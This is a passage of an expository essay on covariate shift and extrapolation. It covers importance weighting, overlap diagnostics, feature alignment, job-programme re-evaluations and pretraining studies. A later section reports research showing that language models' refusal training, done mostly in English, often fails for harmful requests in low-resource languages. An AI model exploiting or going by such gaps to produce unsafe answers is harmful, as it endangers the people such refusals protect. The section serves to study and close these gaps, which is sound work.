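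Strict overlap is even harder to satisfy when features follow bell curves. D'Amour and colleagues point out that any difference in means then violates it, because the weights grow without limit in the tails. Suppose inputs have 1,000 independent bell-curve features, and deployment shifts each mean by 0.1 standard deviations. The mean squared weight for one feature is e^0.01, or about 1.01. The weights of independent features multiply, so the mean squared weight for all 1,000 is e^10, or about 22,000. Dividing a million training examples by that number gives an effective sample size of about 45.

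The two distributions have the same support, so this is a practical violation, not a structural one. Guessing from one feature whether an input came from training or deployment is right 52% of the time, but the best guess from all 1,000 features is right 94% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits the accuracy of any such guess to 1 − η, so η can be at most 0.06 here. They also prove that the fraction of inputs kept by trimming to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most the best guess's error rate divided by 0.1, which is 57%. In this example, trimming keeps only about 18%.

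The limit doesn't apply to correlated covariates. If the 1,000 covariates are copies of one quantity, shifting them all by 0.1 is the same as shifting one covariate by 0.1. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a million-pixel image doesn't behave like a million independent features. But a new lens, a new compression setting and a different season can each change the images slightly in a different way, and those changes add up as independent shifts do.

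### Hull, support and nearest example

King and Zeng check whether a case lies inside the convex hull of the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this check breaks down with images. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

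They then counted how many test images lie inside the hull of the training images, using 10, 20 or 30 features picked at random from the 512 that a network computes for each image. Others had trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
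| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so there is no shift to detect. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that well-performing models extrapolate all the time, in the sense that they predict on inputs outside the convex hull of the training data, and that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalizes.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it uses and found most test images inside the convex hull of the training data there. He still agrees that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in one CIFAR collection was outside the hull, by 10% of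 the hull's diameter on average and by up to 27%. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that the distance is not negligible in feature space either. Engineers also use the hull to keep an optimizer close to its data, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull for cases where the ordinary one is too conservative.

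Much of the dispute goes away once we separate the hull from the support and from the distance to the nearest example. Suppose the training inputs are 1,000 random points on a circle of radius 1:

| New input | Inside the hull? | Inside the support? | Distance to the nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another random point on the circle | Almost never | Yes | About 0.003 |
| The centre of the circle | Yes | No | 1 |
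| A point 0.01 outside the circle | No | No | About 0.01 |

Importance weighting requires deployment inputs to lie within the support of the training distribution, which can differ from the convex hull of the training sample. If training and deployment inputs follow the same distribution on a circle, every weight is 1 and the method works, although practically every new input falls outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a similar two-dimensional illustration. An input at the circle's centre passes the hull test, although the training data contain nothing like it. King and Zeng's hull check is therefore useful as a warning when there are few covariates, but with hundreds it flags practically every new input.

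Distance is also an unreliable measure of overlap when there are many features. In the example with 1,000 shifted features, two training inputs are typically 44.7 apart, and a deployment input is typically 44.8 from a training input. Individual distances vary by about 1 either way, which hides the 0.1 difference. The Lipschitz bounds have the same weakness because they depend on distance.

### The case for features

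Most differences between images don't affect whether a classifier labels them correctly. Suppose the roadside camera prints the year in the corner of each picture, the archive dates from 2025, and deployment is in 2026. Every deployment image is then outside the training support, but the archive is still useful because an engineer can crop out the year so that the two supports overlap.

If the average loss depends on an input only through some of its features, training and deployment data need to overlap only on those features. Weighting on features also never increases the variance of the weights, because the weight of a feature value is the average weight of the training inputs that share it, and averaging cannot increase the mean square. If only 10 of the 1,000 shifted features affect the loss, an engineer who knows which ones can lower the mean squared weight from 22,000 to 1.1.

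Causal researchers have their own version of this, the *prognostic score*, which is a summary of the covariates that contains everything they reveal about the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues note that if strict overlap holds on all the covariates, it also holds on such a summary. This is because the propensity score at each summary value is the average of the individual scores of the people who share it, and an average of numbers between η and 1 − η also lies in that range. The brain scan in the stroke registry worked this way, since late arrivals overlapped with treated patients in scan result but not in arrival time.

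In that example, medical knowledge supplied the feature. With images, researchers usually want a neural network to find it. In *domain-invariant representation learning*, the network trains on labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs together, to find features that give both a low error on the training labels and a small distance between the training and deployment distributions of the features. The theoretical support is the bound that appeared with the impossibility theorems. Its three terms are the training error, the distance between the input distributions and the combined error of the best joint classifier. The method measures and reduces the first two, but nobody can measure the third without deployment labels.

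### Aligned features, opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of what the third term can hide. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. Predicting 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is correct for all training and deployment inputs.

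Now define a feature that adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. Four inputs show what happens to the labels:

| Input | Comes from | Label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Training | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Training | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | Deployment | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | Deployment | 0 | 0.75 |

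Covariate shift holds for the raw inputs but not for the feature, because the same feature value has opposite labels in training and deployment. Any classifier that uses the feature is right about each value in one distribution and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Lowering the training error therefore raises the deployment error, which reaches 100% when the classifier fits the training data perfectly.

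None of the warning signs from earlier sections would appear here, because alignment hid the gap between the training and deployment inputs. The importance weights on the feature are all exactly 1, so their average is 1 and the effective sample size is at its maximum.

A feature that sends each deployment input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. The deployment inputs again fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but 1.25 becomes 0.75 and 1.75 becomes 0.25, which matches the training labels. Unlabelled data cannot show which feature is right, because both give zero training error and zero distance.

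Johansson and colleagues reach the same result with a network that can only choose which of two coordinates to keep. Inputs lie in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 in the top half. Training uses the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment uses the other two. Each coordinate alone predicts the training labels perfectly and has the same distribution in training and deployment, so either choice satisfies the method completely. Keeping the vertical coordinate gives no errors in deployment, but the method can equally choose the horizontal one, which gets every label wrong.

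Aligning the feature distributions of training and deployment does harm when the shares of the labels differ between the two. Suppose half the training images contain a pedestrian but only a tenth of the deployment images do. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses them predicts a pedestrian equally often in both, at some rate r. Its training error is at least the gap between r and 50%, and its deployment error is at least the gap between r and 10%, so the two errors add up to at least 40% whatever r is. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind.

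Johansson and colleagues add that weighting doesn't require equal distributions, only that training cover deployment. They compare a problem where training covers all of deployment in different proportions with one where part of deployment is missing from training. The maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between distributions, is smaller for the second problem, so minimizing it would favor the unsolvable problem. They propose a measure that counts only gaps in coverage. It takes the region where the training density is below a threshold ε and the deployment density is at least ε, and subtracts the region's training probability from its deployment probability. With ε = 0.2, the result is 0 for the covered problem and 0.33 for the other. The result depends on the threshold: for the camera, the region is night and the result is 0.4 with ε = 0.1, but with ε = 0.25 the region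 also includes dusk and the result is 0.5.

Overlap on features is therefore only as trustworthy as the claim that the outcome depends only on those features. An engineer who crops the year from the corner of the image can defend that claim. If a network is trained to find features that make the two distributions look alike, the overlap doesn't support the claim, because the network would have found such features whether or not the claim was true. Features from a network that saw only training data fall in between. Its training didn't reward hiding the gap between the distributions, but it had no reason to keep details that didn't help with day and dusk images, and those may be the ones that matter at night. Fang and colleagues' detector relies on features of this kind.

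As with the brain scan, we can test the claim only in the covered region. If day and dusk images with the same features have different error rates, the features leave out something important.

### Counting nearby examples instead of identical ones

Instead of changing the description of an input, a researcher can relax the requirement that training contain that very input. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet compare how much probability the two distributions give to small balls. Scale the distances so that the largest is 1. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest γ for which some positive constant C satisfies

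P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(ball of radius r around x)

at every deployment input x and every radius r, where P is training and Q is deployment. A larger γ means that training examples thin out faster as one zooms in on a deployment input.

- If the importance weights have an upper limit, γ is 0.
- If deployment is uniform between −1 and 1 and the training density is proportional to |x|, the weights are infinite at zero but γ is only 1.
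- If training inputs fill a square and deployment inputs lie on a line across it, γ is also 1. There are no importance weights here, because a random training example lands exactly on the line with probability zero. But plenty land close to it.
- If deployment includes inputs at some distance from the training support, γ is infinite.

The exponent γ determines how fast a classifier can learn. Suppose the probability of each label changes gradually, and deployment inputs are spread evenly along a line. With n training examples and no deployment labels, the guaranteed error above the best possible classifier shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) when γ is 0 and to n^(−1/4) when γ is 1. Halving it takes 8 times as many training examples when γ is 0 and 16 times as many when γ is 1. With γ = 1, 10,000 training examples help about as much as 1,000 labelled deployment examples, ignoring constants.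 Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can improve on these rates, even one that knows both input distributions exactly.

This measure deals with weights that don't exist, but it doesn't help with night images, whose exponent is infinite. Hanneke and Kpotufe's version, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, can handle separate supports because it compares only how often each classifier in a fixed class disagrees with the best one in training and in deployment. Suppose a new camera doubles every pixel value, and the class contains only flat boundaries through zero. Each boundary puts an image and its doubled copy on the same side, so each classifier disagrees with the best one equally often in training and in deployment. Training examples are then as useful as deployment examples, even if no image occurs in both. When the exponent is higher, training examples are less useful.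 *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) explains that with an exponent of ρ, n training examples count as about n^(1/ρ) deployment examples, so at ρ = 2, 10,000 count as 100.

Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that the classifier that is best in training is also best in deployment. This is an assumption about inputs the training data doesn't cover, and it plays the same role as the choice of classifier class did for Goldwasser and colleagues' abstaining classifier.

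Ball ratios have trouble with inputs that have no upper limit, such as incomes. The transfer exponent is then infinite, according to Zamolodtchikov (2026) in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*. He proposes averaging p(x)^(−γ) over the deployment inputs, where p is the training density, and finding the largest γ for which the average stays finite. Suppose the training density is e^(−x) for positive x, and the deployment density has the same shape but twice the mean. The mean squared importance weight is infinite, so weighting is unreliable, but Zamolodtchikov's average is finite for every γ below 1/2. If the outcome changes gradually, his theory then allows a squared error that shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/2), which is slower than the n^(−2/3) rate when there is no shift and the inputs are bounded.

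Researchers can also fix the radius. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a measure called the *integrated r-transfer discrepancy*, which needs no density ratio. It comes from the variance of a method that predicts each outcome by averaging the examples within distance r. In essence, it averages 1 / P(ball of radius r around the input) over the deployment inputs. On the darkness scale, with day at 0, dusk at 2 and night at 3, a radius of 1 lets dusk images count as neighbours of night images. The measure is then 0.3 / 0.8 + 0.3 / 0.2 + 0.4 / 0.2 ≈ 3.9. A radius of 0.5 leaves night images without neighbours, so the measure is infinite. Choosing a radius of 1 means accepting dusk images as evidence about night, a judgement that the Lipschitz constant also required.

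### What a test can detect

Two-sample tests, which compare two sets of data, respond to any shift in the inputs, as Fang and colleagues pointed out. One popular approach is to train a classifier to tell archive images from deployment images and see whether it beats guessing. The roadside camera shows why this does not detect a gap. The archive is 80% day and 20% dusk. Compare two possible deployments:

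| Deployment | Day | Dusk | Night | Best accuracy at telling archive from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap | 30% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| Only new proportions | 30% | 70% | 0% | 75% |

With equal numbers of images from each source, the best strategy in both cases is to guess "archive" for day images and "deployment" for everything else. This is right for 80% of the archive images and 70% of the deployment images. The test result is therefore the same in both cases, although importance weighting works in the second and misses 40% of the deployment images in the first.

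The two cases differ in their individual scores, which are the probabilities that an image comes from the archive. Day images score 73% with or without the gap. Dusk images score 40% with the gap and 22% without it, and night images score zero. Overlap should therefore be judged by how close the scores come to zero, and for which images.

Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, turn this into a formal check. They say that two-sample tests test the wrong hypothesis, since a study can have good overlap without identical groups. They look instead at the *overlap slack*, the smallest value that any person's propensity score, or 1 minus that score, can take. It is 0.5 in a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin and 0 if some group never receives one of the options. Their *O-value* is an upper confidence limit on the slack.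 It assumes only that the people are independent draws from one population. One version works as follows:

1. Split the data in half and train a model on the first half to predict who receives the treatment.
2. Apply the model to the second half, so that each person has a single score.
3. Measure the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and take a cautious lower limit T for it.
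4. Find the largest slack that allows a gap of T. For groups of equal size, it is 1/2 − √(1/4 − 1/(T² + 4)).

The last step uses the limit from the start of this section in reverse. If the average scores differ by at least 2 standard deviations, the slack is at most 0.15, and if they differ by at least 3, it is at most 0.08. The check is valid even if the model in step 1 is poor, because turning covariates into a score can hide a lack of overlap but cannot create one. A poor model only makes the O-value too large to be informative.

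Lei and colleagues tried a likelihood-ratio version on the job training data described earlier, using the 185 trainees and several comparison groups. The last column gives the estimated loss of precision from the imbalance, compared with a randomized trial.

| Comparison group | People | O-value | Loss of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey, everyone | 2,490 | 0.018 | 75% |
| Household survey, narrower group | 253 | 0.234 | 45% |
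| Household survey, narrowest group | 128 | 0.313 | 23% |
| Randomized control group | 260 | 0.483 | 0% |

A small O-value doesn't prove poor overlap. Trainees make up only 7% of the first sample, so the slack could not have been above 0.07 even if a lottery had chosen them. The loss of precision accounts for this and is easier to compare across rows. A large O-value doesn't prove overlap either, because it is only an upper limit on the slack. The slack for the narrowest survey group could be 0.3 or zero.

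The O-value also counts gaps in both directions, although importance weighting only requires the archive to cover the deployment inputs. If the archive contains snow scenes and the camera is now somewhere it never snows, the slack is zero, but weighting works because the snow scenes get a weight of zero. An operator needs a one-sided version that bounds only the archive's probability at deployment inputs. For example, if 400 of 1,000 deployment images and none of 1,000 archive images have scores in some range, the probability that an archive image scores in that range is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence of a violation, although it is also consistent with an archive in which one image in 10,000 was taken at night.

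Many analysts check overlap by plotting the fitted propensity scores of the two groups. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) includes such a plot for a health survey, with scores from 0.044 to 0.759 and plenty of overlap, and calls it "reassuring rather than conclusive". Such a plot can be very misleading, as in Johansson and colleagues' square example. Each coordinate has the same distribution in training and deployment, so a logistic regression on the two coordinates gives every input a score of 0.5. The plot would show perfect overlap even though the two distributions share no inputs. A more flexible model would find the gap, and Lei and colleagues recommend gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

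### Detectors that see only training data

One-class detectors, like the one that Fang and colleagues used, learn from the training inputs alone. Their scores don't change when the proportions of familiar inputs do, which seems to make them better suited to finding gaps. But they can also reject inputs that are rare in the training data rather than missing from it. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of the archive, and all the rejects are dusk images because those are less common. The detector then rejects a quarter of all dusk images. In the deployment with 70% dusk and no night images, it rejects 17.5% of the inputs, more than three times as many as in the archive, even though the archive covers every kind of input in that deployment.

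Detectors also perform poorly when many features each shift slightly. In the example with 1,000 features, a detector that scores inputs by their density under the training distribution uses only their distance from that distribution's centre. The squared distance averages 1,000 in training and 1,010 in deployment, but it varies by about 45 from one input to the next, so the detector would barely separate the two distributions. A classifier trained on inputs from both can tell them apart 94% of the time, because it has learned the direction of the shift.

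A sensible procedure is to train such a classifier on both sets of inputs and inspect the images with scores close to zero, because no test on inputs alone can show whether a gap affects the loss. The year in the corner gives every deployment image a score of zero, as night does. Missing a gap that matters is worse, because features that align perfectly can have opposite labels, and it takes at least a few deployment labels to reveal this. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the training data imply that the feature value 0.75 has the label 1, so a single deployment example with that value and the label 0 proves that the features are wrong. For the camera, the engineers could label night images whose features match those of dusk images and compare the error rates.

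## How well extrapolation has held up when it was checked

With labelled night images, we could also check how accurate the line, the curve and the other guesses about night were. Researchers in several fields have done this kind of check, extrapolating first and then comparing the result with the true answer. One of the best-known checks comes from economics.

### A job programme with a known effect

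In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme, guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to people with poor job prospects, such as long-term welfare recipients and former offenders. The organisers assigned qualified applicants at random to a job or to a control group that got no help. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compared the two groups' later earnings. The programme raised earnings by $851 a year for women and $886 for men.

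LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to. The table shows his results for men with the household survey. Crump and colleagues and Lei and colleagues later measured how much this survey overlaps with the trainees. The trainees had earned $3,066 on average in 1975, before the programme.

| Comparison group | Its earnings in 1975 | Estimated effect, no adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Adjusted for everything recorded |
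|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized control group | $3,027 | $886 | $798 | $662 |
| Household survey, everyone | $19,056 | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | −$1,228 |
| Household survey, narrower group | $7,569 | −$4,020 | −$3,482 | −$792 |
| Household survey, narrowest group | $2,611 | $697 | −$509 | $397 |

The adjustments are linear regressions fitted mostly to survey members with steady jobs. They are used to predict what a trainee would have earned without the programme. With the full survey, the first regression implies that the programme lowered each man's earnings by about $8,000 a year. The error shrinks as the comparison group's past earnings get closer to the trainees'.

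An economist could have rejected the worst of these estimates without the experiment's results. When LaLonde applied the same regression to 1975 earnings, the trainees appeared to earn $7,624 less than survey men of the same age, schooling and race. Nobody had joined the programme yet, so a model that accounted for the differences between the groups would have found a gap near zero.

The check was less useful for choosing among the remaining estimates. With every recorded variable included, the estimated effects for men ranged from −$1,228 to $1,466 across the six comparison groups from the two surveys. LaLonde found it hard to see how a researcher could choose among these estimates without more data.

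One comparison group of women passed the check but still produced a wrong estimate. It consisted of 118 survey members who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in 1976. Their adjusted 1975 earnings were within $100 of the trainees', and different regressions gave similar results. But the estimated effect was roughly three and a half times the true one, or about $2,100 too high. LaLonde describes the two groups as nearly the same, although the survey women were 41 years old on average and the trainees 33. The trainees had also applied for a job programme, so they probably differed from the survey women in how much they wanted to work, which the surveys did not record.

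### Splitting the error into three parts

A wrong estimate in LaLonde's data can come from missing overlap, from similar people appearing in the two groups in different proportions, or from unrecorded differences. *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data* (Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues, 1998) measured each cause separately with data from a later experiment under the US Job Training Partnership Act. It compared 508 men who had applied for training and been turned away at random with 388 men who were eligible but did not take part. Neither group received training, so any difference in earnings that remains after adjustment is bias. Over the following six quarters, the rejected applicants earned $342 a month less than the non-participants.

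Heckman and colleagues estimated each man's propensity score from characteristics such as age, schooling and recent changes in employment. They then split the $342 into three parts:

- Non-overlap (+$218): some scores occur in only one of the groups. This part is what applicants with such scores add to their group's average earnings, minus what nonparticipants with such scores add to theirs.
- Weighting (−$584): among the scores that occur in both groups, some are more common among applicants and others among nonparticipants.
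- Selection (+$23): applicants and nonparticipants with the same score still earn different amounts.

The first part of the error comes from the uncovered regions, importance weighting corrects the second, and the third comes from a failure of unconfoundedness. The first two parts have opposite signs and partly cancel in the raw difference, so correcting only the second would have changed the error from −$342 to about +$240.

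The selection part is small partly because it is an average over all applicants, with those outside the overlap counted as zero. Among applicants inside the overlap, the selection bias was $38 a month. Dividing 23 by 38 gives about 0.6, the share of applicants inside the overlap, so roughly 40% had scores with no counterpart among the nonparticipants. The programme raised earnings by $44 a month, so even a perfect correction for the first two parts would leave an error of 87% of the effect. However, the standard error of the $38 is $63, so the true selection bias could be zero or several times larger.

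Heckman and colleagues also tested methods that ignore the lack of overlap. Nearest-neighbour matching compares each applicant with the nonparticipant whose score is closest, however far away that is. Its errors over the six quarters were $221, −$166, −$58, $161, $167 and $45. They averaged $62 because the positive and negative errors partly cancelled, but their average size, ignoring sign, was $136. When the researchers kept only the men inside the overlap, the errors ranged from $34 to $123 and averaged $77. The full-sample average was slightly lower, but an analyst with data from one quarter could not have relied on errors cancelling.

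A parametric method that Heckman proposed in 1978 did much worse. It assumes that the unrecorded influences on participation and earnings follow a bell curve, and uses this assumption to calculate the selection bias. Applied to all the men, it had an average error of −$521, larger than the raw difference between the groups. Restricting it to the overlap left most of the error, but restricting and reweighting together reduced it to −$36. The formula had been extrapolating from men with low scores to men with high ones, and a plot of the scores would have shown the gap before anyone looked at earnings.

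Other gaps do not appear in the scores. When Heckman and colleagues matched applicants in Jersey City and Providence with nonparticipants in Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne, the average error was −$216, about five times the programme's effect. The same method had an average error of $47 when both groups came from the same four places. Matching on personal characteristics could not remove differences between local labour markets. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* describes similar evidence from an evaluation of welfare-to-work programmes. Comparison groups from the same state, and usually the same city, resembled participants before the programmes began, even without matching individuals. Groups from different states differed in ways that no adjustment removed. Researchers could have foreseen this failure because they know which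 city each person lives in.

### Forty years of re-examination

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed LaLonde's data and reported that matching on the propensity score came close to the experimental result. They credited this to discarding survey members who did not resemble the trainees. They used only the men with recorded earnings for 1974, which kept 62% of the trainees. The experimental effect for these men was $1,794, twice the original figure.

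Smith and Todd disagreed, finding in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* that the results depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which men went into the sample. Dehejia (2005) replied in *Practical propensity score matching* that researchers need to specify the score separately for each comparison. He may be right, but an analyst without an experiment has no benchmark for checking the specification.

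In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with ten modern methods, some based on machine learning. With the full household survey as the comparison group, the adjusted estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. When they trimmed the data to improve overlap, the estimates moved closer together, but all were negative, while the experimental effect for the same trainees was $306. The standard errors were too large to show that this difference was real. With the other survey, the trimmed estimates clustered around the experimental effect of $1,911.

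An estimate can be accurate on average and still be far off for individuals. With the second survey, one method closely matched the experimental average, but its estimated effects for individual trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 when estimated from the experimental data. Trimming narrowed the range of the survey-based estimates and brought most of them roughly into line with the experimental ones.

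Imbens and Xu then repeated LaLonde's check on 1975 earnings, which the programme could not have affected. Every method gave a large negative "effect", which remained after trimming. Imbens and Xu conclude that good overlap makes the methods' estimates agree but does not ensure they are correct, and that the matches with the experiment may have given researchers false confidence. Poor overlap explains why the methods disagreed, but the failed check on 1975 earnings pointed to a bias that better overlap could not remove.

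### Which shifts pretraining helps with

Machine learning researchers can check extrapolation more easily, because they can train a model on one kind of image and test it on labelled images of another kind. They have paid particular attention to pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset and then trains on data for its task. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) asked whether pretraining helps equally with shifts inside and outside the training support. Their example of an outside shift is a classifier trained on daytime photographs and used at night.

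The analysis starts with a theorem about logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature measures headlight glare, which is zero in every daytime image. Each training step changes a feature's weight by a combination of that feature's values in the training images, so the weight on glare keeps its starting value. The same is true of the weights of a neural network unit that is off for every training input. The classifier's response to glare is therefore random if the starting weights are random, but it may be sensible if they come from pretraining on images with glare. The glare weight makes no difference on daytime images, so pretraining cannot help there. The theorem describes a model trained until its loss is as low as possible, and it generalizes to any direction in which the training inputs don't vary.

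To test the idea on real models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured *effective robustness*. For 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, they plotted ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on shifted images. The points fall close to a line, so a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts its accuracy on shifted images. A pretrained model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on shifted images lies above that line, which excludes the improvement that any better classifier would show.

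The study created four artificial shifts. Two introduced nothing new in deployment. In one, a colour tint that accompanied certain labels in training no longer did, and in the other, some classes became more or less common. Pretrained models had almost no advantage on these two. In the other two shifts, the deployment images either had tints that never appeared in training or were upside down, and pretrained models did substantially better than the line predicted.

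The results on natural shifts were similar, with one exception. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from sketches, and used its scores to divide the sketches into those that could have come from ImageNet and those that could not. They did the same for a collection of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. In both collections, 55 pretrained models gained much more on the images that could not have come from ImageNet than on those that could. But on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs that closely resemble the originals, the models gained very little on either group. No model gained more than 1.8 percentage points, including one with a billion parameters trained on two billion captioned images. The researchers suggest that the newer photographs are just harder, in which case the images their method labelled as outside the support did not really test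 extrapolation.

Pretraining also didn't remove biases in the task's own data. In a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models tend to judge hair colour partly by gender and do badly on blond men. A pretrained model trained further on the whole collection was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. The same pretrained model became accurate and robust, including on men, when it was instead trained on a set of 64 portraits, all of women, in which every photograph had an edited copy with the opposite hair colour. Models trained from scratch on such portraits needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy, and they extrapolated less well to men.

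This is a clear success for extrapolation from the task's data, but the two billion captioned images used for pretraining surely included men, and probably many night scenes and sketches too. An image outside the support of the task's data may therefore be inside the support of all the model's training data.

### Removing a kind of image from training

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) using CLIP, a type of model that learns to match web images with their captions and became known for handling paintings and cartoons well. They trained one CLIP model only on natural photographs filtered from a web collection and another on an unfiltered sample of the same size, so that any drop in performance could not come from having less data.

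CLIP trained without artistic images was worse at recognizing objects in such images at every scale tested. A random sample of the web collection contains an estimated 8% to 14% artistic images. Replacing 13 or 16 million training photographs with artistic images barely affected accuracy on photographs but greatly changed accuracy on artistic images. The researchers conclude that artistic images in the training data largely account for CLIP's performance on them.

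Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a real benefit on sketches, but in light of this experiment, much of it may come from an earlier stage of training that had already covered similar inputs. In the camera example, pretraining on a collection with many night scenes would be like collecting labelled night images from other cameras, and would help only as far as those scenes resemble the new camera's night images.

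Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that are pretrained on many artificial prediction problems and then given a new one. Its guarantees allow the new problems to follow a different distribution, but only if their support lies inside that of the pretraining problems. Pretraining can provide a much wider support, but guarantees of this kind still don't extend beyond it.

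### Safety training in languages it left out

Developers pretrain a language model on text in many languages, then train it to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. A request in another language can therefore be inside the support of the pretraining data but outside that of the safety training data. The model can understand the request, and researchers can test whether it also refuses.

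*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training two models for safety only in languages with plentiful data and testing them in others. On one test, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it gave unsafe answers 1.16% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so 5.88% of the time. On a second test, Qwen's rate was 23.39%. The paper concludes that the training carries useful knowledge, but that it does not transfer reliably to other languages without examples in them.

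Larger models seem to extrapolate better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 European languages and finds that refusal training in English does not reliably carry over to the rest. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behaviour across languages, but smaller models did worse, especially in languages with little data.

The choice of training method can also improve transfer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests ten languages, only four of which appeared in the safety training. Earlier methods mainly protected those four and other widely used languages. The paper's method uses the model's behaviour in well-covered languages to guide its behaviour in others, and it also worked for Swahili and Javanese, where the earlier methods fell short. The method succeeded outside the safety data, but six unseen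 languages are a small sample, and the test comes from the paper that proposed the method.

One explanation for the unsafe answers is how models represent requests internally. According to *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), harmful requests in a language with little data produce similar internal patterns whether they are literal translations or adapted to local culture. Both kinds connect only weakly to the patterns that English safety training relies on. In the previous section's terms, the requests do not overlap with the English ones on the features that matter for refusal. The evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that the weak connection causes the unsafe answers.

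A low rate of unsafe answers can also mislead, because a model that refuses every request has a rate of zero. *Who Bridges Safety?* therefore also measured how often models refused harmless requests after its method was applied, and found rates comparable to the original models'.

Developers could have foreseen the gap, since they know which languages their safety data contain, but its size was much harder to predict. The same recipe gave rates that differed by a factor of five between two models on one test, and by a factor of four between two tests of one model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tries to close the gap by adding the missing data, as the night labels did for the camera. It creates training and test examples for 60 languages and requires each harmful request to keep its meaning after translation and adaptation.

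### Tasks designed to be new

For the largest AI systems, outsiders usually can't check what the training data contained. Some researchers instead write tasks they expect will be new to every system, and the ARC benchmarks are the best-known attempt. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as hundreds of never-before-seen interactive environments in which a player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

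Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of a task.

These scores show that systems can now solve environments whose solutions they could not simply have looked up, provided the test environments stayed private. They are strong evidence of a capability that was almost absent six months earlier, but they do not show how far the environments lay from the training data. The format was public before these models came out, so a developer could have generated thousands of similar games for practice. That would be a legitimate way to build a better system, but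 the score would then measure how well the practice games covered the test and would be weak evidence of extrapolation. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the gain came from such practice. The two September scores also used the same model, so the 37-point difference between them came from the software around it.

A developer could settle the question with an experiment like the one on CLIP, by removing all interactive puzzles from the training data, training the model again and measuring the drop in performance. But training a large model twice is expensive, and only its developer has the data to do it.

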